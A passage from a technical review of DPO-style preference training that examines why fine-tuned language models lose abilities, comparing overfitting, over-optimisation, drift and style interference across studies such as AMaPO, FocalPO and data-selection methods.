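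The multiplier gives the most extra weight to pairs that are easy for a judge, and the target inside the sigmoid also favours them. Accuracy rose slightly with the multiplier but fell by a point with the target, possibly because the ratings were noisy. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more training on easy pairs does harm. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) examines the 10 per cent of pairs with the strongest preferences. Adding a target for these pairs improved results only slightly, because the model already separated them widely. Soft labels helped, and combining them with the target worked best.

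In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a reward model for role-playing dialogue and set the target margin without a judge. They use the same network's text predictions to compute the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A pair therefore has to reach a wider reward margin if the network already finds the chosen response more likely than the rejected one, much as the reference gap sets a higher bar for such pairs in DPO. They report a 13 per cent improvement over the ordinary loss in ranking preferences. The full method also adds new training pairs and a supervised term, so the improvement can't be credited to the target alone.

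## Whether the capability loss is overfitting

If overfitting causes a model to lose other abilities, the model should also fail to improve on unseen preference pairs. When a model steadily improves on unseen pairs while losing those abilities, the decline needs a different explanation.

### Four explanations and what they predict

An overfitted model has learned details of individual pairs, such as a mistaken label, that don't help with new ones. Its margins keep growing on the training pairs while the loss on held-out pairs stops falling or starts to rise. If overfitting causes the capability loss, the damage should come late, once the model has seen each pair several times. During the first pass through the data, every batch is new, so the loss on a batch just before the update measures how well the model does on unseen pairs. If that loss is falling while the model gets worse at arithmetic,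 overfitting is not the cause.

Over-optimisation happens because the training objective is an imperfect substitute for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised against the second model's scores, and tracked the gold score, which can fall when optimisation goes too far. The equivalent in DPO would be held-out margins that improve throughout training while answer quality rises and then falls.

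Drift is a form of forgetting. Every update changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, and training on the preference data doesn't maintain skills the data doesn't cover. If drift explains the capability loss, the loss should grow with distance from the reference model, whether the pairs are easy or hard, and other kinds of training should cause it too.

Interference from style occurs when the model learns a habit that the chosen responses share, such as length, and applies it to tasks where it does harm. The chosen responses in held-out pairs from the same source share the habit, so margins should generalize very well to those pairs.

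| Explanation | Held-out pairs | Timing of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Improvement stops or reverses while training pairs still improve | Late, after repeated passes |
| Over-optimisation | Improvement continues | After an early gain in quality, possibly within the first pass |
| Drift | No particular pattern | Grows with distance from the reference model |
| Interference from style | Improvement continues | Possibly early, in tasks whose format clashes with the pairs |

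More than one of these four can be true of the same run. Over-optimisation describes a result without specifying its cause. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* lists similar responses and weak regularisation among the proposed causes. Displacement and squeezing could also contribute to over-optimisation or drift. Overfitting is the easiest to rule out because only it requires a gap between training and held-out pairs.

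### A run in which the margins carried over

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, from November 2026, measures held-out margins and other abilities in the same runs. It used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 862 examples about US company filings before DPO. DPO used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here 0.034 per cent of all parameters. The loss averaged log-probabilities per token, with β at 0.5, and included a supervised term on the chosen response. Each of the eight runs lasted 180 steps of eight pairs, about two and a half passes through the 549 training pairs.

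The way the pairs were built made them easy to rank. In 378 of them, the chosen response was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, both responses called a software tool with the same arguments, but the rejected one called the wrong tool.

The average margin on the 98 held-out pairs ended within 2 per cent of the margin on the training pairs. The model therefore passed the ordinary test for overfitting, although it still lost abilities. The test was lenient because the same procedure generated both sets of pairs.

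| Task | Required output | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company ticker, section and date from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| JSON | A tool call with the right name and arguments | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five fixed labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

Under the study's plan, which was fixed before six of the eight runs, an ability counted as preserved if it changed by no more than 5 points. Extraction met that standard. JSON narrowly missed it because one of its confidence intervals extended past 5 points. Routing failed in every run, with final accuracies from 48.8 to 76.9 per cent.

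The next table follows routing through training. The last column gives the gradient weight of a pair at the average margin.

| Average margin | Step | Routing accuracy | Invalid labels | Valid but wrong labels | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 20 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 24–30 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% | 0.25 |
| 3.1 | 84–98 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% | 0.04 |
| 5.1 | 112–138 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% | 0.006 |
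| 6.7 | 180 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% | 0.001 |

The timing gives the easy-data explanation some support, because most of the damage coincided with continued training on pairs already in the right order. At a margin of 0.75, the average pair was already reward-correct, and accuracy then fell another 26.5 points to its lowest average. A developer who had stopped at step 20 would have kept most of the model's routing ability.

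The same timing counts against overfitting. Routing accuracy had fallen 12 points by step 30, when the model had processed at most 240 pairs, fewer than half of the training set. It reached its lowest average early in the second pass, then rose by 5 points as the margin more than doubled, from 3.1 to 6.7. The recovery came entirely from fewer invalid labels, since valid but wrong labels kept increasing. Still, most of the harm had occurred by the time the margin reached about 3. Some of the earliest loss may also have come from starting at the full learning rate without warm-up.

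### What could have damaged routing

Over 96 per cent of the margin came from the rejected responses becoming less likely. Pushing them down may not have caused the damage, because the supervised term was also changing the model. The supervised term's weight stays constant while the preference loss's gradient weight shrinks. On the chosen responses, the supervised term therefore had twice the weight of the preference loss at the start and about 24 times as much when routing was at its worst.

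Most of the chosen responses were long analyses, so supervised training on them could by itself have lowered performance on a task that requires a single label. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* has no control run without the supervised term. It also has no run on harder pairs, so it cannot show that easy pairs do more damage than harder ones.

It proposes that style interfered, and that routing suffered most because a bare label is least like the long chosen responses. The errors fit this explanation only partly. When the model broke the routing format, it invented labels in the same capital-letter form as the real ones, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, rather than writing analyses. Most of the errors at the end were valid labels applied to the wrong query, which looks more like lost knowledge of the categories than a change of style.

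The change of style is clearer in extraction. The model began to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". At a margin of about 3, the extraction score was 61.6 per cent under exact matching and 98.8 per cent with a scorer that accepted both forms. Exact matching alone would have suggested a second collapse, when almost all of the drop came from notation.

Drift is also plausible, because the fine-tuning stage taught the routing labels from just 130 examples and none of the preference pairs used them, so nothing in the DPO stage maintained that skill. The model kept its extraction ability even though the preference data didn't include extraction either. But the extraction format wasn't in the fine-tuning data, so the model may have relied on a more robust ability from earlier training. In JSON, where the pairs did train the choice of tool, 35 of the 45 newly wrong answers across the eight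 runs had the wrong company ticker and only 7 had the wrong tool.

The study measured divergence from the reference model only on extraction answers. It rose from 0.022 nats per token at a margin of about 1 to 0.083 at a margin of 5, then stayed level to the end while the margins kept growing. If divergence on routing also levelled off, that could explain why the largest margins added so little damage.

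These results come from training a tiny share of one small model's parameters on three narrow tasks. The margins also depend on numerical precision. Training used a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the same trained matrices gave an average margin of 7.12 on that model but 2.95 on the uncompressed one. A margin of 3 is therefore not a general threshold for capability loss.

### Answers that get worse while the loss improves

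There is better evidence for over-optimisation than for overfitting in direct methods such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR for one epoch. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as smaller values of β let the model move further from the reference model.

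In most runs with a small β, the win rate peaked within the first quarter of the epoch. The model had not yet trained on any pair twice, so repeated fitting of the same pairs cannot explain the decline.

The results fit a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for classic reinforcement learning from human feedback. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, then

quality ≈ d × (a − b log d)

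where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. Beyond that distance, moving further makes the answers worse. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall without settling its exact shape.

SLiC's hinge loss gives no gradient to a pair whose margin has passed 1, yet models trained with it over-optimised about as much as those trained with DPO. This suggests that the decline doesn't require continued training on widely separated pairs, but with a β of 0.01, a margin of 1 requires the log-probability gap to widen by 100 nats, so few pairs may have reached it. IPO, whose squared loss pulls margins back towards a fixed target, led to less over-optimisation, with little or none in the largest model. That supports limiting how far pairs separate, but IPO also kept the models closer to the reference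 at the same β, which may explain the benefit instead.

Neither reward accuracy nor the loss predicted which models would write the best summaries. Their correlation with win rate was close to zero for DPO and SLiC, and weakly positive for IPO only because larger models were better at both. A developer therefore can't detect this kind of damage by monitoring the loss, even on unseen pairs.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also tested whether models were exploiting length, a simple feature that many preference datasets reward. The smallest model's implicit reward depended much more on length than the larger models' did. But correcting the loss for length did not remove the rise and fall in win rate, so exploiting length was at most part of the problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that its method avoided the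 decline on TL;DR and Anthropic's data under weak regularisation, while keeping the model much closer to the reference.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for a single epoch and also found that quality fell while the loss improved. They measured win rate on 500 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The test loss was still declining, which they note is unlike traditional overfitting.

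They suggest that pushing the margins too far can harm abilities acquired in pretraining. But the weights move further from their starting values during training, so a single run can't separate the effect of distance from that of larger margins or more steps. So they also trained nine models with different coefficients on the reference gap, from 0 to 2. Win rate and ranking accuracy moved together when the reference model had more influence, which fits an explanation based on distance.

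Both experiments show quality falling during the first pass over the data, which is earlier than we would expect from overfitting. However, they measured win rates on summaries or chat prompts rather than mathematical ability, and the Pythia models date from 2023.

### Margins and logic across values of β

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a link between large reward margins and poor reasoning. Pollanen trained three models with about 7 billion parameters at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run used LoRA and lasted 200 steps of four pairs. Pollanen then tested the models on 14 short probes, three of them on logic. A model passed a probe if it gave the correct continuation a higher average log-probability per token than the wrong one. For Llama 2 7B, the correlation between the final reward margin and the logic score across the 13 runs was −0.91.

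The correlation shows the direction of the relationship but not how much the logic score changed. Pollanen describes Llama's logic score as essentially frozen across the sweep, so the strong correlation may reflect very small changes in a model that failed the logic probes throughout. For Mistral 7B, the correlation was +0.27 for logic, but −0.70 for formatting and −0.64 for questions containing a negation.

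Margins are also hard to compare between runs with different values of β, because the reward margin is β times the change in the log-probability gap. Mistral's margin was 1.4 at the smallest β and 8.3 at the largest. If Pollanen scaled them by β in the usual way, the gap widened by 2,800 nats at the smallest β and by 83 at the largest, so the run with the larger margin changed the relative probabilities far less. Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, but in DPO's objective it also penalises distance from the reference more heavily.

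Pollanen also argues that ordinary benchmarks can hide this damage. As evidence, Pollanen says that Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at a β of 0.02 while its logic score was strongly negative. But in the paper's results, the logic score at that β was −0.02, the fourth best of the 13 runs.

A second experiment bears more directly on continued training. Pollanen compared Mistral trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.01 with a model trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Averaged over five seeds, the logic score was +0.29 for the shorter run and −0.12 for the longer one. Pollanen concludes that exposure to a higher β does lasting harm. But the second model trained for twice as long, and there was no run of 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training might have caused the loss rather than the higher β.

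None of these results includes margins on held-out pairs, so they cannot show whether the models overfitted. They are better evidence that a model can lose abilities despite a large reward margin, and the routing results show this more directly.

### Similar losses without preference pairs

If drift is responsible, training without pairs should cause similar damage. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models of up to 80 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. It trained each model for one epoch on legal or medical data, then compared the trained model with the original on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour and the ability to follow formats.

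In a comparison under matched training conditions, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.66 per cent and DPO by 2.71 per cent. Fine-tuning uses no rejected responses or margins, so easy pairs did not cause most of the damage in this study. Running DPO after fine-tuning reversed some of the loss. In the Llama models on legal data, instruction following was 13.5 per cent below the original after fine-tuning and 1.7 per cent below it after DPO.

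DPO's average loss is small, but some abilities declined more than others. Knowledge declined little and the Llama models' reasoning fell by only about 1 per cent, but multilingual ability fell by about 9 per cent. Llama's refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1 per cent, and Qwen's tool use by 5.3 per cent. These losses varied between model families, and larger models did not consistently lose less.

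Thede and colleagues also blended the weights of fine-tuned models with those of the original models. Blends closer to the original kept more of its general abilities but gained less on legal tasks. This is what we would expect if drift caused the loss, although they ran the main test on models trained without DPO. The result also gives more reason to suspect the supervised term in the routing study.

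Preference training can also leave general abilities almost unchanged. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses it to update a model's factual knowledge. During this stage, the model's average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.008, well within the measurement error. Half of the training data were general preference pairs meant to preserve earlier abilities, but the study did not isolate their effect.

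In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied how drift affects preferences learned earlier. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, and measured both on held-out pairs. The average margin on helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF was 0.731 after training on helpfulness, and fell to 0.228 after further training on harmlessness. In a different dataset with a much stronger safety signal, the margin on harmlessness rose from 14.1 to 16.9 after further training on helpfulness.

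The gradients of the new objective were almost perpendicular to those of the old one in every setting. To a first approximation, this means that a small training step on the new objective barely changes the loss on the old one. Direct conflict between the objectives is therefore an unlikely cause of the capability loss, which probably built up indirectly over many steps. This evidence is only suggestive, because the measurements covered just the LoRA parameters, and any two directions in a space with that many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular.

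Bhandari and colleagues also divided the held-out pairs into quarters by their margins in average log-probability per token after training on the first objective. The quarter with the largest margins lost margin in some settings and gained it in others, so how easily the model ranked a pair did not reliably predict how later training would affect it.

### Pairs that teach the wrong format

The clearest case of interference from style comes from a model that preference training improved. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to Cantonese in several stages. The supervised stage damaged the models' reasoning, and the smaller model often skipped reasoning entirely. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to repair this, with 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger.

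The repair largely worked. On HKCanto-Eval, a set of multiple-choice tests on Cantonese and Hong Kong, the smaller model's average rose from 48.99 to 59.18 and the larger one's from 61.90 to 64.17. Part of the larger model's gain came from finishing more of its answers. The share of its responses that hit the length limit fell from 24.9 per cent before DPO to 12.5 per cent after. Before DPO, the cause was often that the model kept generating doubts about an answer it had already found.

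The benchmark also required the models to reply with only the letter of the correct option. They did so in 99 per cent of answers before the supervised stage, 70 per cent after it and 10 per cent after DPO. On the 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.29 to 77.38, which is ten fewer correct answers. Twenty-nine of its responses did not begin with an option letter, so the change of format could account for the whole drop without any loss of legal knowledge.

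Cheng and colleagues traced the problem to how they had selected the pairs. They ranked four responses to each prompt by a combined score that included quality, the language of the reasoning, and length. They kept a pair only if its scores were at least 1.0 apart and the chosen response had the longer final answer. The score did not reward following format instructions.

The models learned what the pairs had in common and applied it to new prompts, which is close to the opposite of overfitting. The pairs were also easy by the combined score, because only pairs with a wide gap were selected. But the length rule applied to every pair, so removing the easiest ones would have left the same preference for longer answers in the remaining pairs.

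## What happens when easy pairs are given less weight, or more

If training on easy pairs reduces a model's abilities, giving those pairs less weight should help preserve them, and giving the pairs more weight should reduce them further. Researchers have tried both, either by changing the loss or by choosing which pairs to train on. Most measured the results by having an AI judge compare answers, but a model can do better on that measure while getting worse at mathematics. Only a few of the experiments also tested abilities.

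### AMaPO's case for less weight

AMaPO, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, modifies SimPO, the loss with a constant target margin. Deng and colleagues sort updates into four cases by whether the model ranks the pair correctly and whether the pair has reached its target.

| | Margin at or above the target | Margin below the target |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly ranked | Small update, ideal | Large update, "overfitting" |
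| Misranked | Small update, "underfitting" | Large update, ideal |

DPO's target, β times the reference gap, can be high for a correctly ranked pair and negative for a misranked one, so either kind of pair can reach its target or fall short of it. SimPO's target is always positive, so a misranked pair can never reach it, which avoids "underfitting". But a correctly ranked pair can still fall short of the target and get a large update.

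AMaPO replaces the constant with a target that depends on the other pairs in the batch:

d = (batch average − pair's margin) / (batch standard deviation) × batch average

target = β × e^d if d is above zero, and 0 otherwise

The table applies these formulas to an invented batch with an average margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It uses β = 3, the value Deng and colleagues chose for the Llama 3 8B base model, and compares the gradient weights with SimPO's at a constant target of 1.

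| Reward margin | SimPO weight | AMaPO target | AMaPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 3.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 4.9 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 22.2 | 1.00 |

AMaPO cuts the weight of pairs above the batch's average margin by about half and raises the weight of every pair below it, including those the model already ranks correctly. A correctly ranked pair with a margin of 0.5 gets almost the same weight as a misranked one. If the margins in this batch followed a bell curve, 84 per cent of pairs would be correctly ranked, but only 50 per cent would get a target of zero. AMaPO therefore tests what happens when weight moves from well-separated pairs to all the others, which is not quite the same as reducing the weight of correctly ranked pairs.

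The formula also reverses if the batch average is negative, as it might be early in training. Pairs above the average then get positive targets, and those below it get zero.

### What AMaPO improved

Deng and colleagues trained four models with UltraFeedback prompts and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO, length-adjusted | SimPO, length-adjusted | AMaPO, length-adjusted | SimPO, raw | AMaPO, raw |
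|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 20.8 | 20.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 35.1 |

AMaPO beat SimPO on the length-adjusted score in every comparison, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. The raw win rates differed by at most 1.1 points, less than one standard error. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from winning about as often with shorter answers. On the Llama base model, AMaPO's answers were 11 per cent shorter than SimPO's.

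The RM-Bench results need careful reading because the benchmark defines "easy" by style rather than by how the trained model ranks a pair. A pair is easy if the better response also has the better style, and hard if the better response has the worse style. With the Llama base model, DPO scored 91.6 per cent on easy pairs and 15.0 per cent on hard ones, while AMaPO scored 87.8 and 25.4 per cent.

Deng and colleagues interpret DPO's low score on hard pairs as a sign that it overfits simple patterns. The score is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which shows that the model relies heavily on style. But a model could learn to do this from any pairs whose chosen responses have the better style, whether or not it already ranked them correctly. AMaPO's score of 25.4 per cent is also far below chance, so the new weights reduced the reliance on style only a little.

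They also measured how often each Llama base model assigned a higher probability to the better response, using pairs built from UltraFeedback. On training prompts, DPO scored 64.7 per cent, SimPO 78.1 and AMaPO 77.3. DPO did worst, although an overfitted model should do well on familiar data. Its accuracy was higher on new prompts, at 76.2 per cent, but those pairs set the best response against the worst and were probably easier. The measure also favours SimPO and AMaPO because they train the model's own probabilities without a reference model.

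Results with the Mistral base model support AMaPO better. On responses from unfamiliar models, AMaPO's accuracy was 83.6 per cent and SimPO's was 76.1, while on familiar data they differed by only 1.2 points. We would expect this if AMaPO reduced overfitting in the ordinary sense. With the Llama base model, however, AMaPO scored slightly below SimPO on unfamiliar responses.

### Removing the zero target

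The study's most useful evidence on the easy-data explanation is an ablation in which Deng and colleagues removed the rule that gives well-ranked pairs a target of zero. If extra training on those pairs is harmful, removing the rule should have made the models worse.

| | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base, full AMaPO | 26.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, no zero target | 22.3 | 21.1 | 6.6 |
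| Llama 3 8B Instruct, full AMaPO | 46.1 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, no zero target | 48.6 | 45.0 | 6.7 |

The base model lost 4.0 points on the length-adjusted score but almost nothing on the raw score, and its answers became 20 per cent longer. Deng and colleagues suggest that chosen responses tend to be longer in the pairs the model already ranks correctly, so more training on those pairs teaches it to write longer answers. This explanation is plausible, and it describes a learned stylistic habit more than overfitting.

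Without the zero target, the instruction-tuned model scored higher on both AlpacaEval 2 measures but lower on MT-Bench. Removing the exponential also raised its length-adjusted win rate, to 47.1, and removing both the exponential and the normalisation raised it to 47.2. The full method was therefore not the best for this model on AlpacaEval 2, although Deng and colleagues describe every component as essential. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

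Larger batches make the estimated average more precise. When the batch used for the estimate grew from 16 pairs to 64, ranking accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 24.5 to 25.8 per cent, but the length-adjusted win rate, a measure of judged quality, fell from 27.9 to 22.1 per cent. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to putting too much emphasis on difficult pairs.

### AMaPO and mathematics

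All the results so far concern judged preference or the ranking of responses. The extended version of the AMaPO paper also reports tests of ability, including MATH (competition math problems) and WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning).

| Starting model | MATH, DPO | MATH, SimPO | MATH, AMaPO | WinoGrande, DPO | WinoGrande, SimPO | WinoGrande, AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 1.36 | 2.49 | 1.30 | 76.80 | 77.54 | 78.37 |
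| Llama 3 8B Base | 4.53 | 4.23 | 4.13 | 76.80 | 76.32 | 77.54 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.89 | 2.19 | 1.97 | 76.32 | 76.32 | 77.82 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.23 | 8.16 | 7.82 | 74.66 | 73.32 | 76.24 |

AMaPO did best on WinoGrande with all four models but scored below SimPO on MATH with all four. Deng and colleagues suggest that a positive margin on correctly ranked pairs may help a model produce correct mathematics. This is nearly the opposite of what the easy-data explanation predicts, but the evidence for their suggestion is weak. The models solve so few MATH problems that a handful of answers can account for most of the differences in score. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before preference training, so it cannot show whether any method lowered them.

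### FocalPO's case against misranked pairs

Liu and colleagues begin from the finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, and conclude that such pairs should get less weight. They adapt focal loss, a method from computer vision that multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ so that training concentrates on hard examples. FocalPO multiplies by p^γ instead:

loss = −p^γ × log p

Here p is σ(reward margin), the probability that the model's rewards give to the correct order, and γ is an exponent unrelated to SimPO's target. Differentiating with respect to the margin, as for DPO, gives a gradient weight of

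(1 − p) × p^γ × (1 + γ log p)

FocalPO multiplies the DPO weight by p^γ × (1 + γ log p). Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05 in all their main experiments.

| Reward margin | p | DPO weight | FocalPO weight | FocalPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.93 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.881 | 0.708 | 0.80 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.580 | 0.58 |
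| −10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.30 |

FocalPO hardly changes the weight of correctly ranked pairs but sharply reduces that of badly misranked ones, so the correct pairs' share of the total rises. In the earlier example with 900 pairs at a margin of 3 and 100 at −1, the easy pairs supply 40 per cent of the total weight under FocalPO, compared with 37 per cent under DPO. A pair's weight is greatest near p = 0.1, at a margin of about −2.2. The pairs with the most weight are therefore still clearly misranked, although Liu and colleagues describe the peak as close to a margin of zero.

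The change may be even smaller in practice. For Mistral 7B, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the log-probability gap has to change by 50 nats to produce a margin of 0.5 or −0.5. As the margin goes from −0.5 to 0.5, the FocalPO multiplier rises only from 0.91 to 0.95. Unless many gaps moved much further than that, FocalPO gave the pairs nearly the same relative weights as DPO.

### FocalPO's results

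Both FocalPO models scored higher than the corresponding DPO models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, where an AI judges responses to 500 difficult prompts.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | FocalPO | 54.7 | 49.8 | 34.6 |
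| Mistral 7B Base | DPO | 20.6 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B Base | SimPO | 21.5 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B Base | FocalPO | 22.5 | 20.1 | 17.1 |

Llama's gain of 6.5 points is surprisingly large for such a small change in weights. Mistral's gain over DPO is 1.9 points. The DPO baseline for Mistral is 20.6 here but 15.1 in the AMaPO paper, although both groups started from a Mistral model fine-tuned on the same chat data and trained it on UltraFeedback. Differences in training settings between the two groups therefore changed the score more than FocalPO did.

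Liu and colleagues also compared a factor that favours correct pairs, p^γ with γ = 0.05, to the original focal factor, (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1, which favours incorrect ones. The first did better than DPO and the second did worse.

This comparison is uneven because the exponents differ by a factor of 20. The second version multiplies DPO's weight by (1 − p) − p log p, so a pair at a margin of 2 keeps only 23 per cent of its usual weight. In the example with 1,000 pairs, it would cut the easy pairs' share of the total weight from 37 per cent to 5, whereas the first version raises it only to 40. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that nearly eliminating the influence of easy pairs makes answers worse, but much less evidence about whether giving them extra weight makes answers better.

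AMaPO and FocalPO differ mainly in how they weight misranked pairs. AMaPO gives these pairs almost the maximum weight, while FocalPO cuts the weight of the worst of them by more than half. Both papers report better length-adjusted scores than SimPO's. Neither method changes only the weight of easy pairs, so their results cannot show whether easy pairs do harm.

### Training on the easiest pairs

Leaving a pair out of training goes further than reducing its weight, because it sets the weight to zero. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out the hardest pairs improved the judged quality of the model's answers.

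They measure how easy a pair is by its validation loss. They split the dataset in half, train a model with DPO on one half, and compute the DPO loss on each pair in the other. They do this for both halves of three random splits and average the three losses for each pair. A pair is easy if models that never trained on it still give it a large positive reward margin. A model learns little from such a pair that it wouldn't learn from the rest of the dataset, so this is the kind of pair at fault according to the easy-data explanation.

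Gao, Li and colleagues found that different DPO runs learned pairs in much the same order of difficulty. They trained four models on ten data samples each, for 40 runs in total, and recorded when each of 300 test pairs reached a lasting margin above 0.4. For each model, the average time taken to learn a pair had a correlation of about 0.93 with the pair's validation loss.

They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller dataset of higher quality. Models trained on only the easiest 50 or 60 per cent of the pairs had higher win rates, as judged by a reward model, than models trained on all of them. When the pairs were ordered from easy to hard, win rates rose at first and fell once training reached the hard pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results, so their order mattered little.

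For Qwen2.5 models trained on Argilla-7k, the best share of pairs to keep rose with model size, from 64 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 81 per cent at 14 billion. Larger models may therefore benefit from pairs that harm smaller ones, and the finding that hard pairs are harmful may not hold for today's much larger models.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* supports the same conclusion using a different measure, the gap between a judge's ratings of the two responses. It compares three DPO runs on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs each, with wide, medium and narrow gaps. Models trained on wider gaps did better on AlpacaEval 2. Pan and colleagues found that pairs with wide gaps also tend to have better chosen responses, which could explain part of this result. However, a test with tied ratings suggests that quality alone has a small effect. Training on 2,000 pairs of equally good responses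 and on 2,000 pairs of equally bad ones gave length-adjusted win rates within a point of each other.

### Selection in the other direction

Some research favours hard pairs instead. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* selects pairs whose two implicit rewards are close together. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao, Li and colleagues, whose method removes the pairs with the highest losses first. A pair with equal rewards has a loss of 0.69, compared with 3.05 for a pair with a margin of −3. Training could benefit most from pairs the model hasn't yet separated and be harmed most by pairs it ranks firmly the wrong way round.

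Removing pairs with similar responses can also lower the judged quality of answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* tested the CHES filter, which removes pairs prone to likelihood displacement, on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B. Removing 10 per cent of the pairs lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 9.4 to 8.1, and removing half lowered it to 6.2. Razin and colleagues had preserved refusals with the same filter, so the best pairs to keep seem to depend on the behaviour being measured.

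*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes MixDPO, which keeps all the pairs. It applies DPO to pairs with wider rating gaps, from easy to hard, and then does supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings. The table compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO and with Gao, Li and colleagues' Selective DPO, all on Llama 3 8B.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
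|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

Training on the easiest pairs nearly doubled the raw win rate but did not improve the length-adjusted win rate or the Arena-Hard score. This result is much weaker than the one in the original report, where Selective DPO's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 9 to 16 per cent higher than DPO's. MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on Arena-Hard. Its advantage also depended on using only the pairs with the closest ratings for supervised training. Raising the cutoff for the rating gap from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the length-adjusted score to 3.8.

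### Are the hard pairs mislabelled?

Wrong labels could explain why training on hard pairs hurts. If an annotator marks the worse response as chosen, a model that has learned the general pattern from other pairs will rank the better response higher. This counts as a misranking, and the pair's validation loss will be high. Removing the hardest pairs would then help by removing labeling errors. This could also explain why reducing the weight of badly misranked pairs might help FocalPO, and it would make AMaPO's heavy emphasis on them risky.

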